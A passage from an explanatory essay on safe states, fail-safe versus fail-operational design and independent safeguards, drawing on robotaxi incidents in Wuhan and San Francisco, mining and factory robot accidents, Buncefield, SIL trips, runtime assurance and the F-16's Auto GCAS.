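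A looser version seems more practical. People may approve an unusual route, but they cannot switch off collision avoidance or raise the speed limit. For a few legal stop signals, such as a school bus's stop arms or a railway crossing's lights, the car should require stronger evidence to go than to stop. Cars will then sometimes wait at a broken signal, and other drivers may try to get round them. The gap that Shi and colleagues identified would also remain, because an agent's advice can lead the software to disregard an object while collision avoidance is still on.

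The compromise also assumes that everybody knows which action is the cautious one. At Überlingen, neither climbing nor descending was more cautious in itself, because the two aircraft needed to do opposite things. On the 737 MAX, lowering the nose would have been cautious if the wing had been close to a stall, but the sensor was wrong and the movement was deadly.

A launch abort is also hard to classify. It can save a crew from an exploding rocket, but one triggered by a false alarm would end a healthy flight and expose the crew to a violent escape. NASA lets the crew, ground controllers and the automatic system each start an abort, because the people are likely to have more data than the automatic system. NASA also lets the crew override an automatic abort unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe.

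When it is unclear which action is the cautious one, designers need to decide in advance who has the better information at each stage and train everyone to follow the same rule. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) used in aircraft now works this way. Even an order to stop needs this analysis, since a car that stops in a burning tunnel may endanger its passengers more than one that keeps going.

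## What counts as a safe state

A safe state is a condition in which a machine can remain without causing serious harm. The usual candidate is standing still, but whether that is safe depends on where the machine stands and for how long. A stopped car is harmless in a parking bay, an obstruction outside a fire station and a serious danger in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Failing safe and carrying on

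An emergency stop is an action that ends dangerous motion as quickly as the machine can without causing new harm. The machine may not be in a safe state afterwards.

For self-driving vehicles, engineers use the term "minimal risk condition". SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. For example, a car that stops in a lane open to traffic can meet the definition.

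In a fail-safe machine, the fault itself triggers the safe state, so nobody has to command it. On many heavy vehicles, for example, a spring applies the parking brake and pressure holds it off, so the brake comes on if a hose bursts. This protects the machine but not always those around it. Near Fort Totten, the fail-safe response stopped the undetected train but not the train behind it.

A fail-operational machine keeps performing a vital function after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. This usually takes more equipment. When two computers check each other, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which computer is at fault, so the sensible response is to switch the function off. With three, the two that agree can outvote the other and carry on, provided they don't share a fault. The revised MCAS on the 737 MAX switches itself off if its two sensors disagree, which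 is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without it.

An engineer chooses between the two designs by listing the places and conditions in which a fault could occur and working out what would happen if the machine stopped and stayed there. If the result is acceptable in every case, a fail-safe design is enough, and it is normally cheaper and easier to verify. Otherwise the machine has to keep working after a fault until it reaches somewhere it can stop safely, or its owner has to keep it away from places where it can't.

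### From a robot arm to life support

The table lists eight machines, from the one that tolerates stopping best to the one that tolerates it worst. The times are rough.

| Machine | What must keep working after a fault | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in a factory | Brakes that hold the arm up, and the grip on its load | Until somebody secures it |
| Haul truck in a mine | Steering and brakes | Seconds to stop, then brakes until recovery |
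| Car on a side street | Steering, brakes, warning lights, doors, a voice link | Seconds to stop, the rest until help comes |
| Car on a fast road | All of these, plus propulsion and sensors facing sideways and backwards | Up to a few minutes, to reach a shoulder or exit |
| Train in a smoke-filled tunnel | Traction power, ventilation, radio and a clear track | Minutes, to reach a station or a way out |
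| Chemical reactor | Cooling, stirring and pressure relief | Often hours, until the reaction dies down |
| Aircraft | Flight controls, instruments and electrical power | Minutes to hours, until it lands |
| Life support in space | Air circulation, oxygen supply, carbon dioxide removal and cooling | Until the crew repair it or leave |

Even a robot arm can be unsafe when stopped. If it has pinned someone against a fence, an emergency stop holds it there, so rescuers need a way to move the arm without its motors.

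A stopped haul truck must not roll away, even with its engine off. On a slope of one in ten, the brakes of a truck that weighs 500 tonnes with its load have to resist a downhill force equal to the weight of about 50 tonnes. Mining companies can still manage stopped trucks well because they also control the surrounding traffic. They can hold every other driverless truck and close the road, which a robotaxi company can't do in a city.

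The two rows for cars differ mainly because of other drivers. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a stationary car and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The driver needs about 17 metres to stop at 30 km/h and about 69 metres at 80 km/h. The driver may not have 69 metres if a van ahead hides the stationary car until the van swerves. If a robotaxi can brake but can no longer change lanes, stopping in its lane is therefore a reasonable safe state on the side street but a poor one on the fast road.

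In January 2015 a Washington Metro train stopped after meeting heavy smoke in a tunnel near L'Enfant Plaza station. The operator asked to return to the station, but the control centre had let the following train into it. Then the third rail lost power and the train could not move. One passenger died and 91 people were injured, according to the NTSB. Stopping would have been sensible for a faulty door but was dangerous in smoke, and the train's ability to leave depended on its own equipment and on the position of the train behind it.

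In a chemical reactor, shutting the feed valves does not stop the chemicals already inside from reacting. On December 19, 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida lost cooling during a heat-producing reaction. It exploded about ten minutes after the operator reported a cooling problem, killing four people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the cooling system had no backup. Plants have separate shutdown systems for such faults, but even those need a way to release heat and pressure.

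An aircraft's safe state is on the ground, so it has to stay controllable until it gets there. When geese disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 over New York in January 2009, the captain started a small auxiliary engine that supplied electricity to the flight controls. He landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and all 155 people survived. Life support on a space station has no equivalent of landing unless a return vehicle is docked. Even stopping only the fans is dangerous, because in weightlessness warm exhaled air does not rise away from a sleeper's face.

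### Stranded on a ring road

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis began to stop in the middle of roads in Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police began receiving reports around 9 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

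A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The share of the fleet affected is unclear because reports of Baidu's fleet size in Wuhan range from "hundreds" of cars (Los Angeles Times) to more than 1,000 (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*).

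One passenger, Lu Guanggu, described his evening trip to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and the usual 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls, while the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, the car played a recording that gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors, but he stayed inside because of the traffic.

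One passenger saw a message on the car's screen promising staff within five minutes, waited ten, then reached an agent through the SOS button and got out. Another pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. He called the hotline more than 20 times before anybody answered.

The police reported no injuries, but Wang mentions videos of other vehicles that had run into the back of stopped robotaxis. Lu therefore risked a rear-end collision if he stayed in the car and being run over if he got out. Passengers can't make that choice well on their own because they don't know whether the car will start moving again or how soon help will come, and the staff who might have known were hard to reach.

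The police attributed the outage to a "system failure" without saying which system. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. A later commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), states as fact that a lost cloud connection triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, but it names no source.

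Lu's account fits that explanation. He said his car pulled off the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, which suggests that it could still move and steer and had stopped for some other reason. But this is one passenger's memory of one car, and it cannot establish the cause.

An official at Wuhan's transport bureau said on April 2 that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation, but none had appeared by early September. According to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April, finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and then gradually began issuing licences again, but neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. On September 5, 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not explained the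 fault or what it had changed. Regulators may know more than they have published, but other operators and cities can't learn from unpublished findings.

Several American companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles are often designed to pull over if they lose their connection to remote staff. Zhu thought the cars in Wuhan should ideally have done the same. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires driving systems to handle on their own an unstable connection or a loss of remote assistance.

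### Pulling over with a person underneath

Pulling over can also be the wrong action. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against a pedestrian signal and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Koopman reconstructs the next seconds from two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

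| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and sound |
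| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The car stopped when it did only because her body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

The manoeuvre followed a sensible rule that a car should move out of its lane after a minor collision, because staying there may cause another. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found had led the car to keep moving. The software failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. It classified the crash as a side impact. Exponent found no failure of hardware or software, so the machine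 caused harm while its parts worked as designed.

A simple calculation shows why such a rule needs more certainty than the car had. Suppose that staying stopped in the lane for a minute carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a second collision that seriously injures somebody, and that moving off would seriously injure anybody under the car. Moving is then safer only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. These figures are invented, but no plausible figures would have justified moving in this case, because the software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

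Better detection would help, but designers should also choose the default by asking which mistake would be worse. A car that waits unnecessarily blocks a lane for a minute on a 25 mph street, while one that moves when it shouldn't may kill someone. Koopman's shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), suggests that the car could have waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

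Remote staff could not have prevented the first impact. They could probably have prevented the dragging if the car had stayed stopped, because they connected within five seconds and saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet. But the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and was already pulling over when they connected.

The US regulator, NHTSA, reached a similar conclusion. In November 2023 Cruise recalled its software because, in wording NHTSA later quoted, the car might try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise acknowledged that one reason the state gave was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

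Much of the technical evidence comes from consultants whom Cruise paid. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers almost none of the communications between the two companies. Koopman is independent, but he relies on the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports for his facts. The timeline is still fairly credible because it is unflattering to Cruise. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

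A car needs to stay put after any contact that might involve a person, but leave a fast lane on its own if it has only lost its connection. The Cruise car in San Francisco moved while a woman was under it. If the unofficial explanation is right, the cars in Wuhan stayed where they were when they should have moved. A rule of always waiting for remote confirmation would have helped the woman but left Lu stranded on the ring road.

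### Stopping in front of an ambulance

There is still a good case for stopping as the usual default. Halving a car's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, and a stationary car can't run anyone over. Braking also needs fewer working parts than changing lanes and depends less on the software having understood the scene. An industry insider quoted by 金融科技日报 defended the Wuhan stoppage as a deliberate safety strategy.

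The Wuhan outage gives this view some support, because more than 100 stops, several in fast traffic, led to no reported injuries. But that is a small sample. Even if the stops had been independent, no injuries in 100 stops would be compatible with a true injury rate of about three in 100, which would be far too high for a manoeuvre that a large fleet might perform every day.

A car that stops to avoid a crash can also harm people who were never at risk from that crash. By August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work, for example by blocking a fire engine or driving into an emergency scene. That month its staff reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying one car had left promptly and the ambulance had room to pass the other.

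These reports show that the problem is real, but they give little idea of its size. They don't consistently record how long each delay lasted or how it affected the patient, and they don't compare the cars with human drivers, who also block fire engines. Federal evidence on unwanted stops has a similar weakness. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* describes how NHTSA analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking while investigating hard braking and complete stops by Cruise cars, then closed the case after the company agreed to a recall. That count can include many stops that were harmless and some that were necessary.

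Even a short delay to emergency crews can matter. In a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for every minute without resuscitation and a defibrillator. A firefighter can shout at a human driver to move, but an empty car may not respond to shouting or gestures. Telling cars to keep moving would not solve this. In February 2026, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove through a scene that police had closed off, according to *萝卜快跑"大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (Gioino, 2026).

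Stopping is therefore often the right first action but a bad final state. A stop in a traffic lane might be acceptable for ten seconds while the software searches for a way out, but not for two hours. Designers can set a time limit in advance and specify what the car does when it expires. They can also give firefighters a way to move the car by hand, and remote staff a way to move it slowly, as Waymo's 2 mph tool is meant to do. The remote tool needs a connection, however, and in an event like San Francisco's power cut, many cars may need it at once.

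If a car can't leave a road without outside help, the company can keep it off that road. Apollo Go partly followed this approach when it returned to Wuhan in August 2026. 金融科技日报 reported that service had resumed only in outer districts, away from the crowded centre and its main roads. A stopped car is less dangerous there, but the restriction doesn't show that the cars can now reach the roadside when their connection fails.

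## Protection that works without the supervisor

Keeping a robotaxi off fast roads protects its passengers even when nobody in the control centre is paying attention. Some faults take effect too quickly for anyone to intervene, so protection against them has to work without a supervisor. Engineers call a safeguard an independent protection layer if it works even when the main controller and the other safeguards have failed. Examples can include a fence or a relief valve, which opens when the pressure inside a vessel pushes on it hard enough.

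### Keeping people away from the machine

A fence around a factory robot needs a gate so people can bring in parts and make repairs. If the gate is interlocked, opening it stops the robot. ISO 13855, the international standard for placing such safeguards, assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If the robot takes half a second to stop, a person walking through the gate covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the gate must be at least that far from anything the robot can reach.

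Platform doors similarly keep passengers from falling in front of moving driverless trains. They normally open only when a train has stopped in the right place.

A mine can't fence off every haul road, so it uses permission zones like Rio Tinto's, which admit only vehicles shown on the control system's map. These zones are weaker than fences because they depend on radio, positioning and an accurate map, while a fence still works during a software fault.

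Keeping people out of a zone protects them from faults nobody foresaw. In March 2019, two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine in Western Australia, after rain made the road slick. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports that the loaded truck was travelling at 27 km/h and the empty one at 14 km/h, and that no workers were present. The state's code of practice advised mines to suspend work in bad weather but gave no specific guidance on heavy rain.

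### Why people go in anyway

Separation doesn't protect people who have to work beside the machines. The water cart that collided with a driverless truck, for example, had permission to be on the road. According to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, a controller had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted it or marked it on the ground, so the driver of the oncoming water cart had no visible reason to expect a turn.

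At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a semi-autonomous bulldozer ran into a manned excavator. NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* found that piles of excavated material had restricted the view from the excavator. The excavator operator and the person supervising the bulldozers had also talked without establishing where all the bulldozers were. Rescuers freed the trapped excavator operator, who was unhurt, according to Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision*.

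Recovering a stopped machine can be dangerous too. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two driverless trucks that stopped, as designed, when a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. The mine sent two operators to recover them by hand, and as they tried to board, both trucks drove forward. A truck waiting for a signal can look the same as one that somebody has disabled, so WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field.

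Nobody died in these mining incidents, but factory robots have a longer and worse record. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. Maintenance was mentioned in the records of 24, and 34 involved stationary robots. A stationary robot can usually hit only somebody within its reach, so most of these people had approached the robot. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found that stationary robots were also involved in 54 of 77 severe accidents between 2015 and 2022.

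The maintenance jobs were often small. Of the 17 deaths with a recorded type of maintenance, 12 happened while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Such jobs interrupt production and may take only a minute, so people are probably more tempted to skip the shutdown than for a major repair.

Maintenance came up in 8 of the 19 deaths before 2005 and in 16 of the 22 from 2005 on. The increase may partly reflect better records, because the share of cases naming the type of robot rose from 53% to 91%. The number of deaths stayed roughly constant while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot has probably fallen, although Layne had no count of the people working near robots.

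Less serious injuries seem to have fallen as well. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, only one of them for a death, and the annual number fell by 51% over the period. Uncaged robots accounted for 336 claims and caged ones for 150. These figures are weak evidence for cages, because there was no record of whether the robot was caged in the other 590 claims, and nobody counted how many robots of each kind there were.

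The standard protection during maintenance is called lockout. A worker switches off the robot's power, puts a personal padlock on the switch and keeps the key, so neither a colleague nor a remote controller can restart it. Lockout doesn't prevent falls or strains, and 202 of the Ohio claims involved robots without power. Finding a fault may also require the power to be on. An even better protection is to put the sensors and the places that jam within reach from outside the fence.

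### Trips that the controller cannot block

A process plant can keep people away from a distillation column, but escaping vapour can drift past any fence, so the plant also needs protection that acts on the process itself. A safety instrumented system, often called a trip, has a sensor, a logic unit and a device that makes the process safe, usually a valve. On a column, a small dedicated computer might close the feed valve when a level sensor detects too much liquid. All three parts are separate from the ordinary control system, so a bug in the controller or a jammed control valve doesn't disable the trip.

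Two international standards govern such systems. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both use four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a trip that is needed no more than about once a year, the level depends on the average chance that the trip fails when needed. For a safeguard that is needed more often or works continuously, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures.

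| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, if in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

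A trip spends nearly all its life waiting, so a valve can seize without anyone noticing. Only a test, or a real emergency, will reveal it. On average, a hidden failure begins halfway between two tests, which gives a simple approximation:

chance of failing when needed = hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

If hidden failures occur on average once in 50 years and workers test the trip every year, the chance that it will not work when needed is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or one in 100. If the company tests the same equipment only every five years, the chance rises to one in 20, and nothing in the control room would look different.

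This calculation covers parts that wear out or break at random, but not a trip designed for the wrong hazard or installed incorrectly. The standards try to prevent such mistakes through reviews, competent staff and control over changes, but nobody can reliably calculate a probability from these measures. A SIL 2 certificate is therefore weaker evidence than one would assume from its number.

### Multiplying the layers

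Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often a fault will get past every safeguard and cause an accident. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initial fault by each independent layer's chance of failing.

Suppose a fault that could overfill a column occurs once every ten years. An operator who gets an alarm fails to stop it one time in ten, and a trip fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an overfill is

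1/10 a year × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 a year

For a company with forty such columns, that would mean one overfill somewhere in 250 years.

A common assumption is that an operator fails one time in ten. This is reasonable only if the operator has a clear alarm, a known action to take and enough time. It would have been far too optimistic at Milford Haven, where there were 275 alarms in 11 minutes.

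The multiplication also requires the layers to be independent. If the operator's alarm and the trip use the same level sensor, one broken sensor disables both, and the analyst may count only one of them. Counting the trip gives

1/10 a year × 1/100 = 1/1,000 a year

or one overfill in 25 years across the forty columns.

This rule is deliberately crude, and it overstates the risk somewhat because it counts only one layer. Suppose the sensor causes six of the trip's ten failures in every 1,000 demands, and the logic and valve cause the other four. When the sensor fails, the operator gets no alarm and cannot help. When the logic or valve fails, the operator stops nine faults in ten. About 6.4 faults in 1,000 get past both the trip and the operator, which means roughly one overfill per column every 1,600 years. Counting both layers would understate that risk by a factor of six.

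The answer is worse if the ordinary controller also uses that sensor. If the reading sticks too low, the controller can overfill the column while the alarm stays silent and the trip fails to act. The same fault starts the accident and disables both the alarm and the trip, so neither should count as a layer of protection.

### The switch at Buncefield

On December 11, 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The vapour exploded at 6:01 a.m. and injured 43 people, but nobody died. In 2011 the site's regulators published *Buncefield: Why did it happen?*, which explains how two layers of protection failed.

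Staff watched the tank's level through an automatic gauge. At about 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck while petrol continued to flow in. The high-level alarms used the same gauge, so they did not sound. The tank began to overflow at about 5:37 a.m. A supervisor who knew about the fault could easily have stopped the filling in those two and a half hours, but the display showed no sign of danger.

The second layer was a separate high-level switch, which should have sounded an alarm and shut off the flow. It had its own sensor, so it would have passed a simple check for independence. But workers tested the switch by moving a lever, which needed a padlock to hold it in the working position afterwards. The people who installed and used the switch did not understand this and fitted no padlock. The lever dropped, so the switch could not detect the rising petrol.

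With the lever in the wrong position, the switch was certain to fail, so an estimate of a one in 100 chance of failure would have been badly wrong. More frequent tests would not necessarily have helped, because a test could succeed and still leave the lever in that position. The test needed to end with a check that the switch still worked.

The gauge had also stuck 14 times in just over three months, a rate of about 50 a year. Most of these failures did not lead to an overfill. But if one in 50 had gone unnoticed during filling, the switch would have been needed about once a year. A layer-of-protection calculation that assumed it would be needed once every ten years would then have understated the risk tenfold, even with a working switch.

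### A train that set off backwards

On June 1, 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Seaside Line set off in the wrong direction from the Shin-Sugita terminus and hit the buffers about 25 metres away, injuring more than a dozen people. The line had no safeguard that could replace a driver. Platform doors could not help because the victims were on board.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's 2021 report traced the accident to a broken wire that should have carried the direction command to the motor controllers. By design, the controllers kept the last direction received if the command disappeared. The train had just arrived, so the last direction was towards the buffers. The station's equipment had ordered a change of direction and received confirmation from the train, so the automation let the train depart.

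Here the safeguard confirmed that the train had registered the order, but it should have checked which way the motors would turn the wheels. Keeping the last command can be sensible during a brief interruption when a train is already moving, but it is dangerous at a terminus, where the next movement is always in the opposite direction.

A remote supervisor would have had little chance of stopping the train in time. A train accelerating at 1 metre per second squared covers 25 metres in about seven seconds, and the supervisor would first have had to notice that it was going backwards. An independent sensor on the wheels could have detected the wrong direction within one second, when the train had moved half a metre and was travelling at walking pace. The sensor would have needed to know only which way the train was meant to leave, without access to the direction command.

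### A simple backup for a complex controller

A wheel sensor works because "do not go backwards" is an easy rule to check. Much of what a self-driving car does is harder to specify, and engineers can't test its software in every situation it will meet. Runtime assurance is a way to use such software without having to trust it completely. A simple, verified monitor takes control before the machine crosses a safety limit. It works in five steps:

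1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as a speed and a steering angle.
2. The monitor uses a simple model of the machine to predict where the action would lead.
3. If the machine would stay within its safety limits and the backup could still keep it there, the monitor lets the action through.
4. Otherwise a switch gives control to a simple backup, such as full braking in a straight line.
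5. The complex controller gets control back only when the machine is well inside its limits, so that the two do not keep alternating.

Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which may be a few pages of code, instead of the whole controller. The hard part is the switching rule, which must act early enough for the backup to prevent the harm, but not so early that it interrupts a controller that was working correctly.

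A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 13.8 metres to stop. If the brakes act without delay, the monitor must order full braking by the time a stationary obstacle is that far away.

A control barrier condition makes this gentler. It defines a safety margin, *h*, which must never fall below zero. For the car, *h* is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop:

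h = d − v² ÷ 2b

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* is the speed and *b* is the strongest braking available. The condition limits how fast the margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how cautious the monitor is. With α at 0.5 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres a second, and a margin of 2 metres by at most 1 metre a second. This limit approaches zero as the margin does, so the margin never becomes negative.

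For the braking car, the condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration, *u*, that the controller may choose:

u ≤ b × (αh ÷ v − 1)

| Distance to obstacle | Safety margin | What the monitor allows at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 46.2 m | Acceleration of up to 4.6 m/s² |
| 40 m | 26.2 m | Braking of at least 0.4 m/s² |
| 20 m | 6.2 m | Braking of at least 5.4 m/s² |
| 13.8 m | 0 m | Full braking, 7 m/s² |

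At 60 metres the condition barely restricts the controller. At 40 metres it requires slight braking, and the monitor changes nothing if the controller already planned to brake harder.

### When the monitor is wrong

The mathematics guarantees that the car will stop in time only if the model and the measurements are right. Suppose the monitor waits until the calculated margin is zero and then brakes fully. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only half the assumed deceleration, the car hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h. If the road is dry but the sensors overestimate the distance by five metres, it hits at about 30 km/h. If the software does not detect the obstacle, the monitor has no distance to put into the formula and lets the car continue at 50 km/h.

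Designers can allow for the first two errors by assuming poor brakes and a distance that is five metres too long. The car would then start full braking 32.6 metres away instead of 13.8. On a dry road that is more than twice as early as necessary, so the car would stop or slow down needlessly more often, which could cause rear-end collisions.

Such a margin does not protect against an obstacle the software has missed. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the pedestrian but could not predict her path, so a monitor that relied on the same predictions would have had the same problem. A monitor that measured the distance to anything solid ahead might have braked earlier, but it would also have raised false alarms for objects beside the road.

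In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) try to monitor a car's perception. Several AI models identify the objects around the car, and a monitor excludes any model whose results differ too much from the others'. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to simpler software that groups laser measurements into shapes and classifies the shapes by fixed rules, for example treating cylinders as pedestrians.

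This is a sensible design because the backup doesn't share the AI models' training. But if all the models miss the same pedestrian, they agree with each other, and the first monitor has nothing to exclude. The backup also relies on the laser sensor, or lidar, which feeds the AI models too, so dirt on it could affect both. When the car cannot resolve a problem, it alerts a remote operator, who becomes responsible for safety. That is reasonable if the car has already stopped, but if it is still moving, the operator's response time is again a problem.

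### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The best-known record of runtime assurance comes from aircraft in which the complex controller is a human pilot. F-16 pilots can fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a tight turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. Such crashes account for about 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a description of the plane's automatic ground-collision avoidance system by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

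The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It acts at the last instant because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would not tolerate a system that interrupted them early.

The US Air Force introduced Auto GCAS on F-16s in late 2014. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the company repeated that count when it announced an Israeli order in 2026. The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

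The system is credited with twelve saves in about 12 years, roughly one a year in a fleet of more than 600 aircraft. The figures come from the company that makes the system and the air force that uses it, and each save depends on someone's judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was diving. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind, but a dozen saves cannot confirm that figure.

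Pilots can override Auto GCAS, but the developers became cautious about this after early flight tests, in which pilots could always overrule an earlier version. Mark Skoog, quoted by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, recalled that a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The testers concluded that giving pilots complete authority would reduce their protection. This is a good argument for limiting overrides in the last seconds before impact, when a disoriented pilot is likely to be wrong.

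The system, like any other monitor, depends on its inputs. On December 8, 2020, an F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed at night in Michigan, killing its pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that he had become disoriented in cloud. At one point he was at 7,500 feet, diving at 45 degrees and 550 knots, roughly ten seconds from the ground. An immediate pull at seven times the force of gravity would have recovered the aircraft in about 2,000 feet, but he pulled at no more than four, and the dive steepened.

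That aircraft had a simpler system that could only warn the pilot. It relied on a radar altimeter under the fuselage, which could not measure height at such extreme angles, so he would have received no warning. Auto GCAS might not have saved him either. AFRL describes it as relying on GPS as well as the terrain map, and the aircraft's GPS had lost its satellites. That fault contributed to the pilot's disorientation and might also have weakened the automatic protection.

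In December 2025 a Taiwanese F-16 pilot lost consciousness and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before repeated radio calls from another pilot woke him. A remote human prevented a crash, but only because the aircraft was high enough to lose 14,000 feet first. On January 6, 2026, another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. Taiwan had ordered Auto GCAS for its fleet but not yet installed it. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) quotes a former instructor, Huang Yang-te, who warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system cannot work if the aircraft's mission computer has failed.

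### A learned controller on a distillation column

Runtime assurance and separate trips are particularly useful when nobody wrote the controller's rules by hand. In early 2022, a learned controller from the automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation column in Japan for 35 days at a plant owned by the chemical company JSR. Yokogawa had developed the control method with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours the actions that score well.

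The column was hard to automate because it used waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, and the supply varied. Conventional controllers could not handle the variation, so operators had adjusted the valves by hand. The companies reported that the learned controller kept the product within its quality limits and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much of the waste heat as possible. ENEOS Materials, the plant's new owner, adopted the controller permanently in 2023, after it had run for nearly another year, through summer and winter. Yokogawa has since reported using several controllers of this type at a Saudi Aramco gas plant.

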